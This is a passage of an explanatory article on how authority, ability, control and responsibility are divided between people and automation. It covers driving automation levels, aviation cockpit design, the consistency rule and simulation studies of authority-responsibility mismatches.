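# Authority, ability, control and responsibility in shared human-automation control

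## What do authority, ability, control and responsibility mean when a person and a machine share a task?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, use the concepts of authority, ability, control and responsibility to describe how a person and a machine divide a task. Authority is about who may act, ability is about who can act, control is about who is acting, and responsibility is about who must answer for the result. These concepts matter wherever a machine does part of a job that a person once did alone, as in airliners, cars and surgical robots. A person using a hand tool normally has all four, but with automation the machine can have some of them while the person keeps the rest.

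A car on a motorway is steering itself within its lane and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver's job is to watch the road and step in if something goes wrong. After forty quiet minutes, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary truck. The automation does not brake. The driver looks up, brakes too late and hits the truck. The police and the insurers turn to the driver, because the person behind the wheel of such a car counts as its driver whatever the automation is doing.

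### The four terms

Control means influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the controlling party prefers. This normally requires a closed loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, acting and perceiving the result. On the motorway, the automation runs such a loop for lane position and speed. A driver looking at a phone is not watching the road and, even with both hands on the wheel, can only steer without seeing the effect. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

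Control also comes in degrees. Designers often draw it as a scale from all human to all machine, but the two shares do not always add up to 100%. If the driver expects the car to brake for the truck, but the software leaves such obstacles to the driver, nobody brakes and there is a control deficit. If both steer along different paths, there is a control surplus and their steering inputs conflict.

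Ability is having what it takes to perceive the situation, choose an adequate action and perform it. It depends on time, tools and information as well as skill, so the same person can have it at one moment and lack it at the next. The driver in the example may have twenty years of experience and still be unable to avoid a truck that comes into view a second before impact. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, write that a person may fail to act because they do not notice the hazard, misread what it means, misjudge what will happen next, or run out of time despite getting all of this right. Machines have ability in the same sense, and theirs also varies, for instance when bad weather degrades a car's sensors.

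Authority is what an actor may do. It includes permission to carry out some share of the control and permission to change how control is divided, which is called change authority. In the example, the automation may steer and brake while it is on, but it may not switch itself on. The driver may brake, steer, and turn the automation on or off at any time. Two pilots have a similar arrangement. Only one flies at a time, but the captain may take over whenever they choose, and a set exchange of words marks the handover. Designers decide most of a machine's authority long before anyone uses it, within limits set partly by law.

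Responsibility has two senses that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Prospective responsibility is a duty assigned in advance, such as the driver's duty to watch the road and keep the car from hitting anything. Retrospective responsibility is assigned after an event such as a crash, when people ask who must explain it, take the blame or pay for the damage. The duty is meant to motivate the driver beforehand, and it also gives people a standard for judging the driver afterward. Philosophers distinguish further senses. The responsibility a person feels can also differ from the responsibility others assign, as when a driver comes to regard the car as the one driving.

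A car cannot be sued or feel remorse, so in practice the people and companies behind it bear the machine's share of responsibility. Developers are commonly held responsible for making sure the machine behaves correctly by the standards of the time, and operators for using it as the manual prescribes. A court may turn this division into percentages after an accident, but it is rarely described beforehand in more than a sentence or two.

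Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but someone still has to act. A driver who is able and allowed to brake will not do so if he or she trusts the car to brake. The usual design rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

Who has control in the example depends partly on how driver and car work together. In the 1970s, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished between sharing and trading control in their work on undersea robots. When control is shared, "both human and computer are active at the same time" (quoted in Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018, *A topology of shared control systems*). When it is traded, they take turns. For example, driver and car share control when the steering wheel nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane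 while the driver also steers. They trade control when the car drives itself until the driver takes the wheel back.

The fields that use the term "shared control" have not agreed on a single definition. Abbink and colleagues propose a fairly narrow one, in which a person and a robot act together in the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes taking turns. It also excludes warning lights, which help with perceiving but leave the acting to the person, and stability systems that make corrections faster than any human could, since the person could not do that part of the task alone.

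In supervisory control, the machine pursues some goals by itself while a person sets those goals, watches and intervenes when needed. Abbink and colleagues credit the idea to a 1967 article by William Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a remote robot. Some researchers treat supervision as a special form of traded control, because the supervisor perceives and thinks but does not act until taking over. The driver on the motorway is a supervisor in this sense, and most of the time only pays attention.

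Trading control lets the person attend to something else, but Abbink and colleagues say it requires the system to recognise every situation that needs a human, and to alert the person early enough to get back into the loop. That is hard to guarantee when the limits of the automation shift with the road, the light and the traffic. They suspect that shared control copes better with these shifts, because the person stays physically involved and can feel what the machine is doing. They concede that solid evidence is lacking, since researchers, themselves included, have mostly compared shared control with manual control and seldom with traded control.

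The division can differ from one level of a task to another. Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch (2016), in *Layers of shared and cooperative control, assistance and automation*, separate an activity into strategic, tactical and operational levels, and also into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The driver in the example chose the route and decided when to join the motorway, and the car holds the lane. Different people, or a person and a machine, may therefore control the route and the brakes.

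Designers call these choices function allocation, meaning the decision about which agent, human or automated, performs which function. *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments* (Kim, 2011) defines it as covering every agent in a team. Paul Fitts's 1951 list, an early and still famous guide, sorted tasks by whether humans or machines do them better. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods still start with that comparison and then consider cost, regulation and workers' health and safety.

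Comparing driver and car task by task misses the work that automation creates. When the car takes over steering and speed, for example, there is a new job of checking that the car is doing them properly. A critical review, *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), treats such coordinating work as part of the allocation, and requires each agent to be capable of performing all its functions together as well as each one singly. A motorway driver can watch a road and can brake hard, but the design relies on the driver watching for forty minutes with nothing to do and then braking hard within a second, which the same driver may not be able to do.

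### Levels 2 and 3

In the car industry, SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to how the driver and the system divide the "dynamic driving task". This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, and noticing and responding to objects and events on the road. It does not include choosing a destination.

The motorway car is a Level 2 car, in which the system continuously steers and manages speed within certain limits while the driver notices and responds to what happens on the road. The driver must also supervise the system by monitoring it, correcting it when it does something inappropriate, and completing any part of the driving it leaves undone. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart for general readers, states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features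 are engaged", and adds that this is true even with feet off the pedals.

At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, but only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as slow traffic on certain motorways. The person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road. This user must respond to a request to intervene, which is an alert to take over promptly, and to any evident failure of the vehicle. In one of the standard's examples, the system issues a request because emergency crews at a crash scene are sending traffic off at the exit, and the user takes the wheel and becomes the driver again. Level 3 is therefore traded control with a warning period, and the length of that period matters a great deal. Inagaki and Sheridan later criticised the definition on this ground among others. In Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh's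 summary of the critique, Level 3 as it stands carries risks for both drivers and manufacturers, and the remedy starts with working out the best design for the request to intervene.

The levels describe the roles that the person and the system are expected to play. In ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the SAE document, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A level therefore shows what the designers expect of the person, but not whether the person is doing it or could. It also doesn't determine who is liable for a crash, since SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal". Regulators and courts turn the role into an obligation. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a public guide from the US road safety agency, the Level 2 driver is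 "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle. The guide uses the same phrase for the system itself at Levels 4 and 5, where it can only mean that the system has the job of driving, because software cannot be put on trial.

### How the four come apart

In the last second before the crash, the driver is still permitted to brake but is no longer able to prevent the crash. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this kind of case and warn against blaming an operator who had almost no time to act "just because every authority was given to him/her".

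Either the machine or the driver may be able to act but not permitted to. Suppose the car's sensors had detected the truck and the car had working brakes, but the designers had allowed the system only to sound a warning. The machine would have been able to prevent the crash but not permitted to. For the driver, Inagaki and Sheridan describe two forms of lane-change protection. In hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while if it classifies a manoeuvre as dangerous. In soft protection, the wheel only stiffens, and the driver can override it by pushing harder. If the car is wrong and the lane is free, hard protection stops a driver who sees the road correctly from changing lanes.

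A duty can also remain when a person has neither the authority nor the ability to fulfil it. If hard protection holds the car in its lane just as the truck appears, and the driver has too little time to do anything anyway, the driver is neither allowed nor able to steer away. The Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, nevertheless requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", and a judge who read that literally would find that the driver still had that duty.

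A person can have little control over a task and still be well placed to answer for the result. One of the Level 2 examples in SAE International's standard is a car that parks itself while its driver stands outside, holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the path, the driver lets go and the car stops. The driver does almost nothing, but can see the whole manoeuvre, is allowed to end it at any moment, and can do so by lifting a thumb. This driver contributes less than the motorway driver but is in a much better position to answer for what happens.

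### A second meaning of "authority"

Not everyone uses "authority" to mean permission. When a car brakes on its own because the driver is late, Inagaki and Sheridan describe authority as passing temporarily from the human to the machine. If authority means permission, the designers had already given it to the car, and control passes to the car when it brakes. Some function-allocation models go further and give an agent "authority" over a function when the design assigns that agent to carry it out.

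Whether authority means assignment or permission determines what counts as a mismatch between responsibility and authority. On the motorway, the car is assigned to steer and keep its distance, but the driver is responsible for both. If authority means assignment, there are two mismatches for the entire forty minutes, however alert the driver is, and an analyst can find them from the design. If it means permission, there are none, because the driver is free to take over throughout. The mismatch is then between responsibility and ability. It appears only near the end, and finding it requires knowledge of that particular driver, road and moment.

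## Where does the consistency rule come from, and what exactly does it require?

The consistency rule is a design rule that limits responsibility to authority and authority to ability. Its first half is older than automation and comes from writing about managing people. Human factors researchers took it up in the 1980s, when computers began to recommend decisions that people still had to answer for. Engineers later added ability and control.

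### Authority and responsibility among managers

Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer, published his principles of management in 1916. One of them ties responsibility to authority. According to HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management*, he defined authority as "the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience". *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)*, a summary of his ideas, explains that by responsibility Fayol meant sanction, the reward or penalty that goes with using power. He thought responsibility arises wherever someone exercises authority. A mine manager who orders the crew to skip a safety check would therefore answer for any cave-in that resulted.

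Fayol was concerned about people who give orders and never answer for them. He argued that commercial managers deserved higher pay than senior civil servants because, in his view, the civil servants had authority without responsibility. The consistency rule deals with the opposite case, people who must answer for something they had no authority over. Fayol's principle requires responsibility to be at least as great as authority, and the consistency rule requires it to be at most as great. Together they imply that the two should be equal.

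If a carmaker authorizes its car to brake by itself and nobody is responsible for bad braking, this doesn't break the consistency rule for the driver, but it breaks Fayol's principle that authority comes with responsibility.

### Answering for a machine's advice

In the 1980s programmers were building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in fields such as medical diagnosis. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods examined the position such a program puts its user in by imagining a typical session. The user starts the program, collects the data it requests and types them in. The program offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it. The user mostly serves to connect the program to the outside world, but is still responsible for the outcome.

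The user has the authority to override the machine in principle, but Woods doubted that this means much in practice, because the user can only accept or reject the machine's output. Some users might reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others might stop making decisions and never override it, because the consequences for them of wrongly overruling a computer would be too severe. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind.

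If authority means permission, Woods's user has it, since nobody forbids an override. The user mainly lacks ability, and Woods gives several reasons. Spotting a wrong answer takes expertise, which a person who leaves the diagnosing to a machine every day may lose or never gain. He quotes an account of circuit designers whose program lays out a chip but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

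Developers can lower the user's ability further. Woods notes that expert systems often displayed confidence numbers as if they were measurements, when the underlying method could only rank the answers. He had also heard developers worry that good explanations would help competitors copy the product, or would make users skilled enough to leave and compete with their employer. Both worries give developers a commercial reason to keep users from understanding results they are responsible for.

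Woods analysed an imaginary system and left readers to judge how typical it was. As evidence of the double-bind, he cited earlier work on simpler decision aids and a steel mill where automation had turned operators into supervisors. He therefore explains well how the double-bind could arise but gives little information on how often it does. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied real technicians working with an expert system.

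Woods describes two ways out. The first is to hand over authority and responsibility together, as people generally do when they refer a problem to a human specialist. The second is for the user to keep both and treat the machine as a source of information, much as a manager treats a member of staff. Such a program might identify flaws in the user's plan, warn of side effects or flag a missing precondition, which gives the user more to go on than a finished answer would.

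### From the pilot's responsibility to the pilot's needs

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots, Billings (1991) assumed that the human operator would continue to bear "the ultimate responsibility for the safety of flight operations" and asked what else a pilot must have to bear it. He noted that US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to fulfil this responsibility. His first principle is that the human operator must be in command, and his other principles follow from it.

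Billings argues that a pilot must be involved in a flight to command it, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that are flying. Involvement requires a steady flow of information about the flight's state and progress. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because computers fail in unpredicted ways. Monitoring only works if the automation is predictable, because the pilot judges it against a mental picture of how it normally behaves. If it often surprises the pilot, the pilot can't clearly tell when it has failed.

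Billings added two principles that also apply to the machine and to air traffic controllers. Automated systems should monitor the pilot, since people also fail. Every party must also know what the others intend, because nobody can tell whether a descent is a mistake without knowing where the aircraft is supposed to go.

The argument begins with authority, which regulations supply. Almost all the rest concerns ability, and the principles amount to a list of what a supervisor needs to step in at the right moment. Formal authority provides none of these things, so a captain may be allowed to disconnect any system on board and still not know which one has gone wrong.

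The weak point of Billings's argument is its starting assumption that the pilot has ultimate responsibility, which he calls axiomatic in civil aviation. He does defend keeping a human on board, because weather and equipment are unpredictable and people can pick out faint signals, reason under uncertainty and cope with situations no designer foresaw. These are reasons to want a pilot in the cockpit, but they don't show that the pilot should carry all of the responsibility. One could also reverse the argument and say that if designers cannot keep a pilot informed about some system, then by Billings's own steps the pilot is not in command of it, so somebody else should be responsible for it.

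US aviation rules make the pilot in command legally responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is on the ground. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports a talk in which Pritchett criticised the gap between authority and responsibility in these rules. Because the law fixes responsibility, designers can only try to raise authority and ability to match it.

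### Adding ability and control

By the early 2000s, accident researchers were also writing about the link between authority and responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues, who proposed the present form of the rule in 2012 with highly automated cars in mind, credit this link to *Nine steps to move forward from error* by Woods and Cook (2002) and *Reconstructing the human contribution to accidents* by Dekker (2002). They call it a "double bind", a term Woods had used in a 1985 article for a trap for the user. Flemisch and colleagues use the term to mean a tie between two things that ought to match, and they extended that tie to ability and control.

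Their version begins with duties assigned in advance. An actor's duty should cover only the control that the actor is permitted to exercise and able to handle. The actor's authority should not exceed its ability.

Flemisch and colleagues argue that responsibility without enough authority and ability would be unfair to the person who bears it. They also argue that authority without ability would be unwise, because someone would be allowed to do something they cannot do properly. In one of their examples, a parent and a young child cross a busy road hand in hand. The child is less able to judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and is responsible if something goes wrong.

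They add the condition that whoever had more control, or the people behind that actor, should bear more of the responsibility. In the most extreme breach, the automation does the whole control task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

This condition applies to what has already happened, whereas the ordering applies to duties assigned in advance. The distinction matters if, for example, a passenger grabs the steering wheel and causes a crash. The passenger had no authority to steer, so if the ordering applied to blame, he or she could bear no responsibility, which would be absurd. The ordering makes sense as a limit on the duties that designers and lawmakers assign, and the condition about control covers the passenger's responsibility for the crash.

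The condition about control is harder to reconcile with another of their examples, a rider on a horse. A rider on a loose rein directs the animal only indirectly, but Flemisch and colleagues say that the rider keeps most of the responsibility, and that the breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range. If the horse chooses its own path for much of the ride, the rider has most of the responsibility without most of the control. The condition could still hold if choosing the rein length counts as control, because the rider can shorten the rein at any time and so controls how the work is divided, even when the horse is doing most of it. However, this reading would also let a carmaker argue that a driver who can switch the automation off is in control for the whole trip.

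### Drawing the rule

Flemisch and colleagues also devised a diagram for checking a design. It shows a horizontal scale from all human to all machine control, with a bar above for the divisions of control the human can handle and a bar below for those the machine can handle. In their first example, the human can handle any division, but the machine always needs at least 20% human control, so its bar stops at 80%. In another example, a difficult driving environment, the human also needs a lot of help, so only divisions in which the human has 20–40% and the machine has 60–80% will work.

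Smaller bars mark the divisions the designers have allowed, usually a few narrow zones that correspond to levels of automation. A solid outline marks the zone in use, and a dashed outline marks an available one. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means the actor may move to another zone, and a dashed arrow means the actor may only propose the move. Vertical lines show how much control each actor is actually exerting. The letter C marks the division that is supposed to be in force, which may differ from the actual one, and R marks how responsibility divides between the human and the people behind the machine.

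For the motorway car, the diagram would show the driver's bar covering the whole scale at the start of the trip. The car's bar would stop short, because a person must look out for stationary trucks. The zone in use is towards the machine end, where the car does most of the driving, while R is near the human end. The gap between them is a warning sign even when nothing is going wrong. In the last second, the driver's bar shrinks to almost nothing, but R stays where it is.

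The percentages are illustrative. The framework has no procedure for weighing steering against watching the road, so nobody could measure whether a car needs 20% human control. The diagram is more useful for checking whether R and the bars roughly line up than for measuring the gap between them.

A driver can do little about most of what the diagram contains. The driver can stay awake and pay attention, but cannot add a new mode or give the car permission to brake. Flemisch and colleagues place those decisions outside the operating loop, in what they call the meta-system. Designers set the machine's abilities, the allowed zones and the change authority before anyone drives the car. After an accident, investigators and courts judge the result, and their findings should inform the next design.

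The manufacturer writes the manual that operators must follow, so it helps determine which duties are the driver's and which are its own.

### The rule as inequalities

The ordering is easy to write down for two actors. Take the whole control task as 100%. For each actor, let R be the share the actor must answer for, A the largest share the actor may carry out, and B the largest share the actor is able to handle. For the machine, R is the share that falls on the people behind it. The ordering then becomes:

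R(human) ≤ A(human) ≤ B(human)

R(machine) ≤ A(machine) ≤ B(machine)

Under the control condition, if C is the share of control an actor actually exercised, then R(human) should be larger than R(machine) whenever C(human) is larger than C(machine), and vice versa.

On their own, the two lines of inequalities are too easy to satisfy. If both R values are zero, nobody answers for anything and no inequality is broken. A sensible design needs a further requirement, that someone answers for every part of the task:

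R(human) + R(machine) = 100%

The diagram already assumes this, since a single R marker splits the whole scale in two. Flemisch and colleagues do not spell out what follows, but it takes only one step. Each R is no larger than the matching A, and each A is no larger than the matching B, so the sums must keep the same order:

100% = R(human) + R(machine) ≤ A(human) + A(machine) ≤ B(human) + B(machine)

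A division of responsibility can therefore satisfy the rule only if the shares that the two actors can handle add up to at least 100%, and the shares that they are permitted to carry out do too.

Suppose a tired driver in fog can handle at most 20% of the control and the car at most 60%. Together they can handle only 80%, so however the driver and the carmaker split responsibility, at least 20 points of it will exceed someone's ability. If the carmaker is responsible for 60%, the driver must be responsible for 40%, twice what he or she can handle. If the driver is responsible for 20%, the carmaker must be responsible for 80%, which is 20 points more than the car can handle. Other splits can be worse. Making the driver responsible for everything exceeds the driver's ability by 80 points.

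| Situation | Most the human can handle | Most the machine can handle | Sum | Divisions that both can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always needs some human control | 100% | 80% | 180% | Human 20–100% |
| Difficult driving environment | 40% | 80% | 120% | Human 20–40% |
| Tired driver in fog | 20% | 60% | 80% | None |

The last row also has no division of control that works. The driver's bar and the car's bar do not overlap on the diagram, because the bars overlap only when the two abilities add up to at least 100%. When the rule fails for lack of ability, the driver and the car cannot do the task safely between them, and rewriting the manual or the insurance contract won't help. They need a third party who can supply the missing 20%, or an easier task, such as driving much more slowly or stopping.

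A crash can happen even when the driver and the car are each able to prevent it, if neither is allowed to. Suppose the car can brake for the truck but is only permitted to sound a warning, while hard protection stops the driver from steering around the truck. Changing the permissions in the software would fix this case.

A sum above 100% does not guarantee that driver and car can handle a situation together, because the percentages don't show which tasks each can do. If both can hold a lane but neither can see through fog, their shares might add up to 120% and they would still miss a truck ahead. The inequalities also rest on the assumption that a person who can handle a large share of control can handle any smaller one. That fails for the motorway driver, who can do all of the driving but may not manage forty minutes of only watching. A bar showing this driver's ability should have a gap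 near the machine end of the scale.

### When two parties answer for everything

The requirement that the shares add up to 100% looks questionable, because responsibility does not always divide. If two lifeguards each have a duty to watch the whole pool, and a child drowns while both are looking at their phones, it would be strange to call each of them only half responsible. Flemisch and colleagues describe a similar case in a cockpit. The pilot who is flying has a high responsibility for the flying, and if that pilot is inexperienced and causes an accident, the captain will usually have to answer for it too.

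The lifeguards are each fully responsible, so their shares add up to 200%. This does not break the rule, because each of them may watch the whole pool and is able to do so. Making the driver and the carmaker each fully responsible would not solve the tired driver's problem, because the derivation holds whenever the shares add up to at least 100%. The driver would then be responsible for 80 points more than he or she can handle, and the carmaker for 40 points more than the car can.

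The conclusion fails only if it is acceptable for nobody to be responsible for part of the outcome. If lightning strikes the road in front of a well-designed car with an attentive driver, people may reasonably call the crash an accident and hold nobody responsible. But a designer who leaves nobody responsible for ordinary hazards, such as fog, meets the rule by giving up on part of the task.

One can also object that responsibility is not a share of control. The captain is responsible for letting an inexperienced colleague land in bad weather, and the colleague is responsible for the landing. These are different acts, and each pilot needs the authority and ability to perform their own. Likewise, a carmaker might be responsible for selling a car that does not detect stationary trucks, and the driver for looking at a phone. It is better to list the duties than to assign percentages. For each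 duty, one can then ask who has it and whether that person has the authority and ability to carry it out. The earlier result still holds in a simpler form, since every duty must be within the authority and ability of someone who has it.

Listing duties also exposes a problem with the machine's line of inequalities. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) applies the same ordering to AI systems. It treats responsibility as something only humans can have, while machines can have ability and authority, and it argues that both should be traceable to the responsibilities of engineers, designers, operators, users and managers. The machine's line therefore compares one party's responsibility with another's ability. For example, a car may be able to brake for trucks while its maker cannot predict when it will fail to. Whether it is fair to hold the maker responsible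 depends on the maker's own ability to test the car, limit where it operates and correct it. The inequalities have no term for that ability, so a fuller version would include a separate line for the maker.

### Tensions within the framework

Before a crash, responsibility (R) is rarely more than a sentence in a manual or a regulation, so designers cannot calculate it and compare it with other quantities. They can still check whether a driver is able to do what a particular sentence demands. For example, researchers can test in a simulator whether drivers can "supervise the system at all times", even though no one can say what percentage of the driving that duty represents.

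The inequalities set an upper limit on responsibility, but Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that having enough ability and authority sometimes also creates a duty to act, such as a duty to help a person in danger. On this view, a carmaker may bear some responsibility if its car could have braked but only sounded a warning. The inequalities alone do not rule out that design, because they allow ability to go unused.

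Authority comes under similar pressure, because people who rate their own abilities highly tend to want authority to match, as Flemisch and colleagues observe. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state the inequality in both directions. They explain that authority should not exceed ability, then begin their practical advice by saying that authority should not be smaller than ability. The second statement may be a writing error, but read literally, the two together require authority and ability to be equal. With Fayol's principle added, responsibility would have to equal both, and nobody could hold any ability in reserve.

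Legal requirements can also conflict with the ordering. In an emergency, a driver may have too little time to judge the situation, and under the ordering should then lose the authority to override the car. Flemisch and colleagues describe prototype cars whose designers knowingly let drivers keep that authority, because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation.

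A designer who finds a mismatch can lower the operator's responsibility or raise the operator's authority and ability, and the ordering does not determine which to choose. For example, a driver may be responsible for noticing every obstacle but unable to keep that up for forty minutes. The carmaker could take over the duty, which is only consistent if the car can detect obstacles reliably. It could also leave the duty with the driver and make it manageable, perhaps by having the driver do enough of the steering to stay alert. If neither is possible, the car should not offer the feature on that road.

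Raising authority alone is tempting because it may take no more than an override button. Doing so satisfies the first inequality but can break the second. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on an AI system's recommendations. The manager is free to reject any recommendation, but cannot tell which ones to reject without taking a real part in the assessment.

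## How can mismatches be counted before a system is built?

A designer can find mismatches by listing the parts of a task and writing beside each one who carries it out and who is responsible for it. If the two names differ, that part has a mismatch. Kim, Amy Pritchett and Karen Feigh turned this comparison into a measure, and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a simulator that estimates how much extra work the mismatches create. Designers can use both before a system is built, when it is still easy to change.

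*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as "the requirement for an agent to execute a task" and responsibility as accountability for the outcome. In this sense, authority means being assigned a task, not being permitted to take it over.

### How the simulator works

The simulator, Work Models that Compute, steps through a team's work one action at a time. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a final report to NASA, describes the simulator's two building blocks, resources and actions. A resource is a fact about the situation, such as an airspeed of 195 knots. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one moment, reading some resources and changing others. For example, "control airspeed" reads the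 current speed and sets a new one.

Each action also has a duration, a time when it is next due, an executing agent that does the work and a responsible agent that answers for the outcome. The same agent may fill both roles.

The program keeps the actions in a list, sorted by when they are due. It takes the first one, moves the clock to that time and passes the action to the agent that executes it. The action then sets its next due time and goes back into the list. When a pilot is checking progress towards a waypoint (a fixed point on the route), the next due time depends on the distance left divided by the aircraft's maximum speed. If that speed is 300 knots, a pilot 20 nautical miles away would check again after four minutes, and a pilot five miles away after one.

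The work is described separately from the agents. An analyst can therefore assign the same action to a pilot, a controller or an autopilot without rewriting it, and rerun the same flight with a different division of work.

*Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) describes a later version that checks for mismatches as it runs. Whenever one agent executes an action that another is responsible for, the program creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent and schedules it immediately afterwards. For example, if the autopilot changes the speed but the pilot is responsible for it, the program schedules a check by the pilot. In Johnson's earlier study, the modellers had to write the monitoring actions into the model themselves.

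These researchers class monitoring as teamwork, which is the work people and machines have to do because they have divided a job. Taskwork is the work the job requires no matter who does it. A pilot flying by hand controls the airspeed, which is taskwork. If the autopilot controls the airspeed, the pilot has to enter a target speed, which is teamwork, and the target is a new resource that nobody needed before.

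### The measure

Johnson's measure has a static part and a dynamic part. The static part is the number of functions that one agent executes while another is responsible for them, where a function is a group of related actions such as "control waypoints". An analyst can count these from the design alone. The dynamic part is the number of actions that the mismatches induce in the simulation, together with their total duration.

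Mismatches can differ greatly in how much work they create. A mismatch over a function that needs one check per flight creates hardly any, while one over a function that needs a check every few seconds could take up much of a pilot's attention.

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a journal article on the same measurement programme, treats mismatches as one of eight issues to examine together, along with others such as workload, interruptions and how well the mission goes. According to the article, improving one measure may worsen another.

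### A descent into Los Angeles

Johnson applied the measure to a simulated Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet towards a runway at Los Angeles. The study compared four ways of dividing the work:

- In the highly automated allocation, the flight computer receives air traffic instructions directly and manages both the route and the descent.
- In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer.
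- In the mixed one, the computer follows the route while the pilot manages the descent.
- In the mostly manual one, the pilot chooses the heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot tracks them.

There were four scenarios. In the first, everything went to plan. In the others, the controller gave the descent clearance too late, the controller sent the aircraft on an unexpected route, or there was an unforeseen tailwind. Each disturbance had three versions, so there were ten flights in total.

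The simulated pilot behaved in one of three ways. An opportunistic pilot responded only to immediate needs, a tactical pilot also made routine checks, and a strategic pilot did both and looked ahead for problems. The pilot could handle at most three, seven or fifty actions at once, and fifty was in effect no limit. Running every combination takes 360 simulated flights.

The model divides the work into ten functions. The table gives the number of mismatches among them and the average number of actions the pilot had to perform per flight with no limit on taskload.

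| Allocation | Mismatched functions, as Johnson counts them | Mismatched functions if the pilot answers for all ten | Pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 6 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 5 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 3 | 773 |

Johnson expected the number of mismatches to fall as the pilot did more of the flying, and it did. The count follows from the design, so this is not really an experimental result. The three mismatches in the highly automated allocation are the waypoints, the vertical profile and communication with air traffic control. The mostly automated allocation gives communication back to the pilot, which removes one mismatch and the job of confirming that the computer has received each message correctly. The mixed allocation gives back the vertical profile, and the mostly manual one gives back the waypoints.

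The count also depends on who is assumed to be responsible for each function. The autopilot controls heading, airspeed and vertical speed in all four allocations. Johnson treats it as responsible for all three, reasoning that it could be certified for these basic tasks. But US rules make the pilot in command responsible for the whole flight. If the pilot is responsible for these functions too, every count rises by three, as in the third column of the table. The allocations rank in the same order, but the mostly manual cockpit now has three mismatches instead of none.

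Johnson also expected the induced work to rise with the number of mismatches, and it broadly did. The two more automated allocations gave the pilot more mismatch-induced monitoring, but only when the pilot was behaving tactically or strategically. Opportunistic pilots dropped this monitoring altogether, and pilots who reached their taskload limit dropped it too. Johnson's account of tactical pilots is slightly inconsistent. In the results section, they face the same mismatch-induced monitoring as strategic pilots, but a later passage suggests that only strategic pilots coped with all of it.

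A busy pilot who stops checking the waypoints is still responsible for them, but the simulation records fewer induced actions. A low dynamic measure can therefore mean either that the design has few mismatches or that the pilot has stopped monitoring. The static count distinguishes these cases because it stays at three however busy the pilot is.

This result comes partly from the model's assumptions. Its designers gave most monitoring a lower priority than other work, so an overloaded simulated pilot was bound to drop it first. The study is evidence of what follows if pilots behave this way, but whether they do would have to be tested with real pilots.

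### Fewer mismatches did not always mean a better design

The mixed allocation had only one mismatch but gave the pilot the most work, about 900 actions per flight. The pilot had to set targets for the descent, as in the mostly manual allocation, and also watch the computer follow the route, as in the more automated ones. The highly automated allocation required the fewest actions, but it mainly changed the pilot's work from setting things to watching them, and the total duration of the actions was not significantly shorter than in the mostly manual allocation.

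No allocation was best in every scenario. In the late descent, the aircraft spent over 40% longer more than 400 feet off the planned profile under the two more automated allocations than under the others. In the tailwind, it stayed closer to the profile under those two, because the computer kept updating its targets while the simulated pilot made corrections less often. The pilot was also interrupted less under the more automated allocations, about once every five flights compared with about once per flight under the others.

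The late descent depends on another assumption. The flight computer limits how steeply it will descend, and a pilot can override the limit. Johnson assumed that the pilot would not notice the limit, to represent how hard this automation is to understand. The pilot is therefore responsible for the descent and allowed to correct it, but lacks ability under the consistency rule because they don't know that it needs correcting. The static measure records this mismatch over the descent in every scenario, whether or not the pilot's ignorance of the limit matters.

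### Three aircraft approaching Schiphol

Ijtsma and colleagues used the simulator to study how pilots and air traffic controllers might divide work in future airspace. In their scenario, three aircraft approach the same runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, one from the west and two from the east. They must merge into a single line, and each aircraft following another adjusts its speed to keep a safe interval. In one variant, the western aircraft asks to land first, for example because it is a medical flight, and the other two have to make room.

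The study groups the work into eight functional blocks and defines five ways of dividing them between the crews and the controller:

1. The controller has all eight blocks.
2. The crews take three: vertical control, lateral control and the aircraft's configuration, such as its flaps and landing gear.
3. The crews also take speed control.
4. The crews also take management of the lateral path.
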